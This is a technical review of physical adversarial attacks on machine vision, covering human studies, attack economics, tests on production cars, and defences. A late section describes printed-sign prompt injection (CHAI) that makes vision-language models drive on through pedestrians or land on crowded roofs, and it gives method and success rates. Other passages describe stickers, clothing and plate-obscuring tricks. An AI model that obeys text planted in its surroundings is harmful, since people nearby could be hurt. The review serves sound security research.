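### Naming the object

If people also read an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, it has become a different sign, and the classifier is reading it as a person would. To check for this, researchers have to ask people what they see.

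Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, asked 106 people to identify painted cars. Their method starts with an ordinary picture, such as a smiling face, paints it on a computer model of a car, and changes the paint to fool a classifier while keeping the picture's edges mostly intact. The researchers reasoned that odd, salient details attract the eye, whereas people are used to seeing decorated cars. Participants chose among the true class, six similar classes and "I cannot tell what it is". For the new method, 49.6% chose the true class, compared with 36.6% and 27.4% for two earlier methods.

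Random choice among eight answers would give 12.5%, so people recognised something. But half did not choose the true class, and without a figure for the unpainted car it is impossible to tell whether the paint or the six similar answers confused them. Participants may also have been naming the picture painted on the car, in which case the result does not show whether the car kept its class. Wang and colleagues left a fourth method out of this task because its pattern has no meaningful content, which would be a strange reason if participants only had to recognise the car.

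The same participants rated how natural the paint looked on a scale of 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues report 60.4% for their method and between 39.6% and 43.4% for three others, and they treat these figures as the shares of participants who found the paint natural. Calculating such a share requires a cutoff score for "natural". A car that everyone rates 6 would get 100% with a cutoff of 6 but 0% with a cutoff of 7.

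### People can often guess the machine's label

A person may recognise an object correctly and still see what misled the machine. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told participants that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to work out which labels it had chosen. They ran eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images, including the 3D objects of Athalye and colleagues.

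The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar things, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, 200 people chose between the machine's label and one taken at random from the other 47 patterns. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The random alternatives might have made the task easy, since a person could match a golden blob to "bagel" by colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the classifier's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the machine's first choice for 71% of the patterns, down from 94% in the first experiment.

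The agreement did not depend on telling participants to think like a machine. In another version, without that instruction, participants picked the best of 48 labels, and 90% of them agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone used 100 handwritten digits that had been altered slightly to make a network misread them. The paper that introduced the attack had reported that humans could not perceive the changes, because viewers still named the original digit. Zhou and Firestone instead asked 200 participants which digit each image looked like, other than the original. Of these participants, 89% identified the network's wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

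These participants knew that every picture had misled a machine, and they would still have called an altered 4 a 4, so the result doesn't show that such attacks fool people. But it weakens the assumption that people who label a picture correctly see nothing of what misled the machine. It also complicates the idea that an altered object simply keeps or loses its class. If an attack works partly by adding faint features of another class, people will begin to hesitate at some point as it grows stronger, and that point will vary from person to person.

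### A contest with human judges

In most of these studies, people rate an attack after its designer has finished it. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed using human judgement to decide which attacks count. Their contest set the deliberately simple task of telling birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, without starting from an existing one or limiting pixel changes, as long as human judges agreed that it was unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle.

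A defender would submit a model that labelled each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstained. One confident error on an image that all the judges had accepted would break the defence. Abstaining during an attack would never break it, but to enter, a model would have to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers would have full access to the code and parameters. Half the prize money would go to the first defender whose model survived 90 days of attacks, and the rest to attackers.

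Requiring the judges to be unanimous excludes doubtful images. If five judges vote independently, an image that 99% of people consider an obvious bird has about a 95% chance of passing ($0.99^5$), while one that 90% consider obvious has only a 59% chance. This favours the defender, because many borderline attacks will fail regardless of how the model classifies them, but it also makes a successful attack hard to dispute. Carlini and colleagues had warned that a defender who decides afterwards what counts as going too far can never be refuted. Here the defender could only appeal against the judges' verdict.

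Brown and colleagues planned to start with a warm-up using three fixed attacks and move to the open contest once researchers could reliably defeat them. They published the rules as a proposal and asked for comments, especially on ways to cheat.

The contest tests only whether an image keeps its class. A picture of a bird covered in purple static would be a valid entry if every judge still saw a bird, even though it would look unnatural. For street signs, judges would have to decide whether a sign would arouse suspicion. Unanimity on that is much harder to get, because people who agree that a sign says STOP may disagree about whether its stickers look like vandalism. Even judging class alone requires a person to check every image, so the proposal limited each team to ten attacks a day. Ninety days without a successful attack would not prove that none exists.

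### Scores computed without people

Because raters are slow and expensive, many researchers use a computed score as a proxy. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures in small windows. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, its value for one window is

$$SSIM(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

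Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightnesses of the two windows, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ measure how much brightness varies within each, and $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how much the two windows' brightnesses vary together. Two identical windows score 1.

Irshad and colleagues use SSIM as a proxy for realism, and the score falls as their simulated damage grows stronger. But SSIM measures similarity to the clean sign, and a realistically worn sign should look different from a clean one. Suppose years of sun have halved the contrast of a real sign without changing its average brightness. The first fraction in the formula is 1, and in the second, $\sigma_y$ is half of $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_{xy}$ is half of $\sigma_x^2$, which gives $1/1.25 = 0.8$. The score drops by a fifth even though the wear is real. SSIM is therefore a poor proxy for whether damage looks natural, though it is a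 reasonable one for whether a change is undetectable.

When Wang and colleagues optimised their painted cars only to fool the model, SSIM was 0.69 and Inception-v3 classified 36.5% of the pictures correctly. Adding a term for natural appearance raised SSIM to 0.76 and accuracy to 39.9%. With the appearance term and no attack term, SSIM was almost 1 and accuracy was 59.9%. Raters judged only the version with both terms, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would notice a rise from 0.69 to 0.76.

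The eyeglass study allows two proxies for realism to be compared directly with human judgments. Sharif and colleagues made a version of the 2016 attack with an $l_\infty$ limit, which caps how far any pixel can change. People marked 30% of those designs as real, compared with 31% without the limit, so the limit made the glasses no more convincing. They marked 49% as real when the designs came from training against a discriminator, which scores designs by their resemblance to real ones. The proxy learned from real designs matched human judgments better than the pixel limit did, though people still found its results less convincing than real designs.

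### From the screen to the street

Online raters differ from guards and drivers in what they know and in the consequences of their answers. Raters who have just read that some designs are artificial look for artificial ones, while a guard has other things to do and almost everyone who walks past is harmless.

In the eyeglass study, raters marked 39% of the copied designs as algorithmically generated. A guard who applied the same standard would stop 390 of every 1,000 ordinary wearers and still miss nearly half the attackers. No guard could do that for long. Real guards presumably react only to much stronger signs, so glasses that failed the rating test might pass unnoticed at a door. In this respect, rating studies probably underestimate the attacker.

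Human ratings may overestimate an attacker's ability to avoid suspicion. Most raters see a single picture, cropped and at low resolution. People on the spot can walk up to the object and touch it, and a neighbour may remember what the sign looked like yesterday. A sticker that looks like old vandalism in a photograph may be suspicious to residents if it appeared overnight on every stop sign in the street.

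More viewing time helps raters find flaws, while too little may leave them unsure what they are looking at. Xiao and colleagues allowed two seconds, while Irshad and colleagues set no limit. Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reports that images designed with human vision in mind can mislead people who have only a short time to look. Drivers also see signs only briefly, so an altered sign that a rater at a desk classifies correctly might still mislead a driver as well as the car.

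Studies mostly report averages, but an attacker needs only one pair of glasses and can choose the most convincing design. Sharif and colleagues found that raters marked the most convincing 14% of the designs for wearing as real at least 60% of the time, about as often as the better half of the copied designs. This 14% may therefore matter more than the 45% average.

However, using the same ratings to choose the best designs and to measure them exaggerates how convincing those designs are. Suppose an attacker tests 100 designs that would each convince 47% of people in the long run, and shows each to ten raters. About 13 designs will be judged real by seven or more raters through luck, but a new group of raters would judge those 13 real only around 47% of the time. To measure how convincing an attacker's best design is, researchers would have to choose it with one group of people and test it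 on another. For a claim about drivers, the second group should see the sign in a driving simulator while doing some other task, and be asked about it only afterwards.

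## Whether real attackers and real systems fit the assumptions

Rating studies test whether people would notice an altered object, but they assume the attacker wants to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues doubt this, arguing that attackers pick the easiest way to reach their goal, which is seldom a computed pattern.

### Easier ways to defeat a stop sign or a guard

They argue that someone who wants cars to crash at a junction has no reason to prefer a method that involves machine learning, and that cruder methods work better at a stop sign. The attacker can knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign, all without technical knowledge. A sign lying on the ground defeats every recogniser, in any light and from any angle, whereas stickers take skill to compute and may not work on the car that comes along.

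A self-driving car has to stay safe when a sign has blown over in the wind, when a junction lacks the sign it should have, and when a pedestrian wears a T-shirt with a road sign on it. Its designers therefore cannot let safety depend on reading every sign correctly. For this reason, Gilmer and colleagues see no obvious benefit in a classifier that withstands tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

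These premises count heavily against the rule that a change must be imperceptible. Eykholt and colleagues never followed that rule, and Gilmer and colleagues call the Eykholt stickers "far from subtle". The remaining objection to the stickers is that putting a bag over the sign takes less effort and is more reliable.

In the scenario of Sharif and colleagues, the attacker wears glasses to make a face recognition system mistake her for a particular person who is allowed to enter. Gilmer and colleagues reply that at a guarded door she would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool the guard as well as the camera. Face recognition makes mistakes, so the guard may have orders to compare each visitor with the picture that the system returns. If the glasses made the system identify her as a film star, the guard would then see that the picture doesn't match her.

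They treat altered number plates the same way. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines might like a plate that software misreads but that still looks normal to the police. But a person will review the photograph if the software misreads the plate, so the driver would do better with something that also defeats the reviewer, such as fake mud, a retractable cover or one of the clear sprays sold to overexpose photographs of plates.

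### When it pays to go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues credit subtle attacks with giving the attacker deniability and extra time, but how much these help differs greatly between altering a road sign and fooling face recognition at a door.

The main advantage of putting stickers on a stop sign, rather than knocking it over, is that they can stay up longer. Suppose 100 self-driving cars pass a junction each day. If someone knocks the sign over and a road crew replaces it a day later, 100 cars miss it. Stickers that work on only 7% of cars but stay up for 60 days affect 420. Human drivers may also notice and report a missing sign, whereas they still stop at a stickered one and have less reason to report it. For an attacker who wants a crash on one particular day, knocking the sign over works better because it affects every self-driving car that passes, not just 7% of them.

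Deniability matters more to an attacker at the door, who is present during the attack, than to one who puts stickers on a sign and leaves long before any car arrives. A visitor can claim to like odd glasses, but a prosthetic mask is hard to explain to a guard who spots it. Glasses also suit a banned visitor better than an impersonator, because if the system fails to recognise the banned visitor, the guard gets no photograph to compare with the visitor's face. Even then, the visitor could use a wig, make-up or another disguise that needs no computation.

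Ma and colleagues, who made posters that cars detect as traffic signs, give another reason for an attack to be inconspicuous. They argue that a poster resembling an advertisement or street art breaks no traffic regulation, raises little suspicion and can go on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle. An attack on an existing sign works only at that sign, and a routine inspection can find it. The legal point is doubtful, since a court would presumably care what the poster was for. But the practical point is a good reply to the easiest-means argument, because the easy way to make a car detect a stop sign is to put up a real one, which every human driver would also see.

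Attackers may also benefit from reusing a design. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer and colleagues, takes a partly different view in it. He argues that the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters little for security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. One sticker design that fools a popular car could go up at a hundred junctions. The attacker would still have to visit all hundred, as a vandal would, so the advantage lies in the design work saved and in how long each attack lasts.

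A designer may also want to know the worst case even if attacks are rare. Goodfellow's answer is to weigh the cost of a defence by how often attackers will be present. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker, $G$ the accuracy that a defence gains on those inputs, and $C$ the accuracy that it loses on ordinary ones. The defence pays if

$$p\,G > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

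He cites an example of a defended model that is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. A loss of 2 points without an attack and a gain of 26 under attack would give that threshold, because 2/28 is 7.1%. Surely far fewer than one sign in 14 carries an attack, so a defence with these figures would make a car perform worse on average. But if each error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 2/2,602, or about one sign in 1,300. The worst case is therefore worth a designer's attention mainly where an attacker can time an error to do the most damage.

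### Attackers outside the laboratory

Some evidence about how real attackers behave comes from people who fool classifiers for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for posts about Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They used physical objects and presumably didn't know how the app worked internally, yet they succeeded without computing anything. Several had just photographed something the app already got wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack.

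The spammers and video pirates they describe also use crude methods. These examples support the argument that attackers use the easiest means available, but they are old and skewed towards attacks that are easy to see. People post pictures of a dog in a costume because it is funny, but if a car failed to stop at a stickered stop sign, investigators might record an ordinary software fault unless someone examined the sign and ran the recogniser on it again. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried. Researchers carried out all the successful attacks on production cars described below.

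### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

An attacker's choice of method also depends on whether computed patterns work on real machines. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that such patterns would not work on a moving car, because a pattern that fools a network at one distance fails at others.

They altered photographs of stop signs with three methods, allowing the one-step method to change each pixel by up to 51/255, a very large change. They then printed 100 signs in each version on A4 paper, photographed them from two distances and ran the results through the YOLO detector. Because the printed signs are small, these distances correspond to a few metres for a full-sized sign.

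| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Search for a small effective change (L-BFGS) | 34% | 33% |

The two stronger attacks roughly halved the detection rate at half a metre but had no visible effect at a metre and a half. The detector already missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so there were few detections left for the attacks to prevent.

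Lu and colleagues also found an attack that had a larger effect from further away. One-step patterns computed against a separate sign classifier cut detection from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at a metre and a half. They suggest that these patterns were coarser and so survived better at a distance. The distance at which an attack works best therefore depends on the pattern.

They also attached large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one run it misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in all the others. Taking a majority vote over recent frames would correct such errors.

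All three attack methods compute a change for a single picture. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most views. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be reduced to "a curiosity with little practical impact". The road-sign stickers and the 3D-printed turtle soon showed that such patterns exist for classifiers.

In December 2017, three of the four researchers behind the July paper described patterns that fooled the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including when made into physical objects (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Detectors had looked harder to fool because they must find an object as well as name it. The researchers called the result surprising, and the patterns required large changes. A moving camera therefore protects a car from patterns made for one view, but not from patterns made for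 many.

### Tests on production cars

Anyone could download the networks used in these experiments. A real attacker usually cannot inspect the software in a car, although researchers often assume otherwise. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists 29 attacks on machine vision, 20 of which require full knowledge of the model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks made without that knowledge. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from a different popular brand, and do not say which result belongs to which car. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. These systems show the driver a sign on a display.

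The researchers wanted to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph limit sign from the car by putting printed patches on the sign. They chose three published attacks that had already worked on models they were not designed for: a version of RP2 for detectors, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from their inventors. The rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better on research models. The team computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patches for each of the five functions, or 30 combinations in all.

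Each car passed each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park, in bright afternoon sun. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Published success on unfamiliar research models | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 for detectors | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
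| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. The published figures did not predict which attack would work. FTE had the best record on research models, and its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

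An attack that works 40% of the time will fail three times in a row in about 22% of cases, so no successes in three runs of one combination proves little. No successes in 84 runs across 28 combinations is much stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

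The results both support and weaken the argument that attackers will use the easiest means. An attacker who picks a published method and an arbitrary car will probably fail, which makes knocking the sign over even more attractive. But an attacker who can rent the target car can test a dozen patches in an afternoon and keep the one that works every time.

### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues found that some cars store a sign and its position until they have passed it, which may explain part of the gap. They call this spatial memorisation. In their tests, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there in every trial, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds.

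If a car stores a sign after detecting it once, an attack that hides the sign has to work during the whole approach. This is even harder for the attacker than beating the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had in mind in 2017. The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, since that attack needs to work only once.

Average success over frames can be the same for an attack that hides a real sign and one that fakes a sign, even when only one of them fools the car. Suppose a patch never hides a sign in the far half of the car's approach and always hides it in the near half. Its average is 50%, but the attack fails every time because the car stores the sign while it is still far away. A fake sign with the same record fools the car every time, because the car stores it in the near half.

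To correct for this, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $n$ measured stretches, with success rate $h_i$ for hiding a sign in stretch $i$ and $a_i$ for making one appear. If the car can see a sign from distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store what it sees, it has $m = d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The system-level success rates are

$$SysHA = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,m/n} \qquad\qquad SysAA = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-a_i)^{m/n}$$

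If a sign is visible from 30 metres, a car moves at 10 metres per second and the storage time is one second, the car has $m = 3$ chances to store the sign. If a patch hides the sign in 90%, 80% and 50% of frames over the three 10-metre stretches, the average is 73%, but the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%. With a storage time of half a second, the car has six chances, and the patch's chance of success falls to 0.36², or 13%. A fake sign with the same three rates appears at least once with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 99%.

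If the success rates per stretch are equal, hiding an object can never be easier than making one appear, because hiding has to work in every stretch and appearing in only one. With five independent stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%.

The formulas make two simplifications. First, they use an attack's average success over the frames of a stretch as its chance of hiding the sign for the whole stretch, although the car might need only one clear frame. Second, they treat the stretches as independent. The same patch in the same light will probably do similarly well or badly in neighbouring stretches, which would make the chance of hiding the sign throughout higher than the product. In the example, that chance could be as high as 50%, the rate in the weakest stretch. The metric is better than a plain average, but it only approximates what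 a car does.

When Wang and colleagues measured success at system level instead of by frames, the rates for three hiding attacks fell on the models they were designed for. RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. RP2 worked in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have stored the sign. On six research models that the attacks weren't designed for, the average success rate was 39.1% by frames and 12.6% at system level. The system-level rate is much closer to the 6.67% measured on real cars.

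Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack fooled did store them. The cars' networks may differ too much from the public ones. Wang and colleagues say they cannot settle this without access to the software.

They also left out the kind of attack that Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated, in which the car detects a sign but misclassifies it as a different one. Such an attack has to work at long range if the car keeps its first classification, but a fake speed limit has to work close up if later classifications replace earlier ones.

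Fake signs have done much better on production cars, as the formulas predict. Ma and colleagues report that their posters succeeded in 97% of tests on the sign-recognition systems of two leading brands. In a simulated driving system, the posters caused unnecessary emergency stops every time. Two members of that team also worked on the four-car tests, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

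### Cameras that follow people over time

Surveillance systems also combine evidence from many frames and often from several sensors. A patterned shirt that hides its wearer in one frame achieves little if the tracking software detects the same person in the next. Many systems add a thermal camera at night, which responds to heat and may not register a printed pattern.

Dela Cruz and colleagues want attack papers to report how long an effect lasts, whether it works across sensors and how realistic the object carrying it is. They describe five successive stages of testing: a frame-by-frame digital test on one model, a physical test at short range, tests with different distances and cameras, tests of tracking over time, and tests on systems that combine visible and thermal images. Most published attacks have passed only the early stages.

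The last stage also includes clothing that the wearer can activate, such as a heated garment that can look ordinary to people and cameras until it is turned on. Asking raters whether such a garment looks natural would not be enough, because the attacker chooses when its appearance to a thermal camera changes.

### Signs that tell the machine what to do

With vision-language models, an attacker can simply write an instruction for the machine to read. Li and colleagues describe a general trend toward more points of failure, from face-recognition doors, where an attacker can only mislead perception, to machines that also reason, plan and act, and can go wrong at each of those steps.

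In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed commands on drones and vehicles controlled by vision-language models. Their attacker cannot see the model's parameters but can send it pictures and read its answers, and also knows the operator's standing instructions. In one example, a car controlled by GPT-4o had stopped for pedestrians at a crossing. A sign saying "Proceed" did not make it move, but the same word in different colours did.

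The attacker finds signs that work by having a second language model generate short commands, then generate more based on which ones succeeded. A search program then tries combinations of wording and colour, keeps the best and samples more like them. It scores each sign on several pictures of the scene because the attacker cannot know exactly which picture the machine will take. Athalye and colleagues averaged over views for the same reason.

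The researchers tried three tasks. A drone in an emergency had to choose an empty roof over a crowded one, a car had to wait for pedestrians, and a search drone had to pick out a police car. The results below show how often the machine gave the attacker's intended answer on pictures that the search for an attack had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
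|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the crowded roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drive on at the crossing | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Follow the wrong car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL2.5, a small open model, gave the dangerous answer at the crossing a third of the time even without an attack, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made this mistake without an attack but followed the signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text. In tests with printed signs and a small robot car, the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time in the best case. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, and these results do not show how newer models would respond.

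Burbano and colleagues use signs with readable text, so they drop the requirement that the change be imperceptible. People may still see nothing wrong, because streets are full of words and "Proceed" could be meant for pedestrians. The attacker no longer has to disguise a strange pattern as something ordinary, only to keep people from realising that the message is for a machine. A study of such signs would have to ask people whom they think the sign is meant for, rather than whether it looks natural.

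The attacker can also choose a place and time that make the message less likely to be noticed. Someone who controls a rooftop can paint a message there that is visible to drones but not to pedestrians. Burbano and colleagues also allow a removable display, which the attacker clears once the machine has acted on it. Such a message has to go unnoticed for only a few seconds, rather than the weeks required of a sticker on a stop sign. But it is harder to explain away than abstract stickers. A person caught with those can claim to be an artist, while a written instruction for a car to drive on at a crossing full of pedestrians is evidence of what its maker wanted.

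Printed commands also weaken the argument that attackers would use the easiest means. Attackers still have to do some searching to find a command that works, but the finished attack is a sheet of paper with a word on it, about as easy to put up as a bag over a stop sign. Unlike a bag, it can let the attacker choose what the machine does next.

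## Defences tested only against known attacks

One misclassified image inside a stated $l_p$ ball refutes a claim of robustness there. But if someone attacking a sign recogniser or a door camera may do anything people would accept as ordinary, there is no agreed set of images to search. Defenders usually run the attacks that other researchers have published and report how many fail.

Such a test gives only an upper limit on how robust the defence is. Suppose the defender runs $k$ attacks, and attack $a_i$ turns each image $x$ into an altered image $a_i(x)$ that belongs to $S(x)$. Then

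$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x'\in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i=1,\dots,k} \mathbf{1}[f(a_i(x))=y]\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within $S(x)$. The right side is the share it labels correctly under all the tested attacks. If one attack fools it on 10 of 100 signs, another on 15, and five signs fall to both, then 20 signs fall to at least one attack and the true share is at most 80%. It could still be zero, because an untested attack might work on every sign.

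### Training on rectangles

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tried to defend against many physical attacks with one kind of training. Eyeglass frames and stickers on a stop sign look different, but both hide part of the object, and Wu and colleagues argue that the need to avoid suspicion keeps that part small. They therefore trained against a simulated attacker who can place one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with almost any colours. A computer can check whether an image obeys this rule, so the rectangle is a formal proxy for not arousing suspicion.

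Their program looks for the worst rectangle in two steps. It first slides a plain grey rectangle across the image to find the position where the loss is highest, then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position. Running PGD at every position would be far slower. A 7-by-7 rectangle has 676 possible positions in a 32-by-32 picture of a sign, and their program tries 169 of them by moving two pixels at a time. Thirty PGD steps at each of those positions would take 5,070 gradient calculations. The two-step search takes 169 loss calculations and 30 gradient calculations.

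A faster version computes the gradient once for the unaltered image and sums its squared values inside each possible rectangle. It then tries the grey rectangle only at the ten positions with the largest sums, or 30 for faces.

The last stage is adversarial training, in which the program keeps attacking the current network and adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. Wu and colleagues compared the result with ordinary adversarial training, which uses small $l_\infty$ changes to the whole image, and with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and outputs the most frequent label. They ran white-box attacks on image files. The attacker could tailor the colours to the defended network but had to keep the original shape of the glasses or stickers.

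| Training | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs, 10 attack steps | Stop signs, 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
| $l_\infty$ adversarial training | 96.95% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.22% | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.51% | 100% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Rectangles, faster search | 95.82% | 100% | 85% | 84% |

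The test used only 40 stop signs, so each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points, but the gap between 62.5% and 90.5% is still about 11 signs.

On a network that recognised ten people, $l_\infty$ training left accuracy below 40% under strong eyeglass attacks, and smoothing left it below 20% even under fairly weak ones. Wu and colleagues describe rectangle training as far better than either, but show its accuracy only as a curve. The $l_\infty$ training had worked against the attack it was meant for. One network trained this way still recognised 73.62% of faces after $l_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, which cut an undefended network's accuracy to 0%.

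Rectangle training has a similar limit. Its rectangles covered about 10% of each face image. When Wu and colleagues attacked the network with square patches of different sizes, it recognised 97% of faces with a patch covering 15% of the image, 81% at 20% and only 24% at 25%. The defence therefore depends on the assumption that a large change would look suspicious.

### Three levels of defender knowledge

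Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, worked with photographs of six road signs they had bought. They applied 90 designs of black and white stickers using the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and an undefended classifier misread all 90. Their defences alter the areas where stickers might be and then classify the sign again. Which areas they alter depends on what the defender knows.

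| Defender | What the defender knows | How the defender chooses areas | Best share of labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blind | That the sign carries an attack, and where the stickers are | Uses the known areas | 92% |
| Semi-blind | The attack method, but not whether or where someone has used it | Runs the attack to see where it would put stickers | 70% |
| Blind | Nothing about the attack | Picks areas at random 100 times and combines the results | 41% |

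A semi-blind defender whose classifier outputs "Speed Limit 45" assumes that the attacker wanted this label. He computes stickers that would make the classifier label other likely signs, such as a stop sign, as "Speed Limit 45". He then fills in the areas of the photograph that those stickers would cover, based on their surroundings.

Only the blind defender is in the same position as someone facing a new attack. The 70% applies to attackers who place their stickers by the method the defender expects. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the defender should assume nearly the reverse, that the attacker knows the defence. Zhao and Stamm did not take the defences into account when making their stickers, so even the 41% might be lower against an attacker who did.

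Local smoothing, an older defence against strongly textured patches, corrected none of the 90 labels in the comparison, probably because the stickers are flat black and white. Existing defences remain vulnerable to unfamiliar patches, according to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026).

### One set of clothes against nine defences

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences for software that detects people. A defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network, kept average precision above 53% against patches of the usual size, compared with 37% for an undefended detector. This advantage disappeared when the patch was 1.5 times as wide and designed against FNC.

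Someone carrying a board that large would look odd, but clothes can cover most of the body. The researchers therefore computed patterns for a shirt and trousers, printed them on fabric and filmed two people turning in a circle. They made four sets: one each against the undefended detector, an adversarially trained detector and FNC, and one against all three together. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

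| Defence | Clothes made for undefended detector | Clothes made for adversarial training | Clothes made for FNC | Clothes made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC (limits strong signals) | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| APE (limits signals near suspected patches) | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
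| LGS (weakens sharp contrasts) | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD (filters busy regions) | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| Jedi (repaints busy regions) | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| UDF (adds a protective frame) | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| SAC (removes detected patches) | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard (detects patches) | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

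The clothes made for all three detectors defeated all nine defences, with success rates from 64.84% to 98.44%, although seven of those defences were not used in the design. SAC and NAPGuard apparently had no effect, since their figures match the undefended detector's in every column.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make adversarial training look much more effective than it is. Clothes made for other detectors hid the wearer from the adversarially trained detector in only 5.47% and 7.81% of frames, but clothes made for that detector hid the wearer in 76.56%. These percentages match 7, 10 and 98 frames out of 128, a small sample from two wearers, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

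Wu and colleagues regard robustness measured on image files as a lower bound on robustness to real objects, because a real attacker also has to cope with printing and changing viewpoints. The clothes test gives some reason for caution, since Jedi did best of the nine defences against the jointly optimised pattern in simulation but came fifth with the real clothes.

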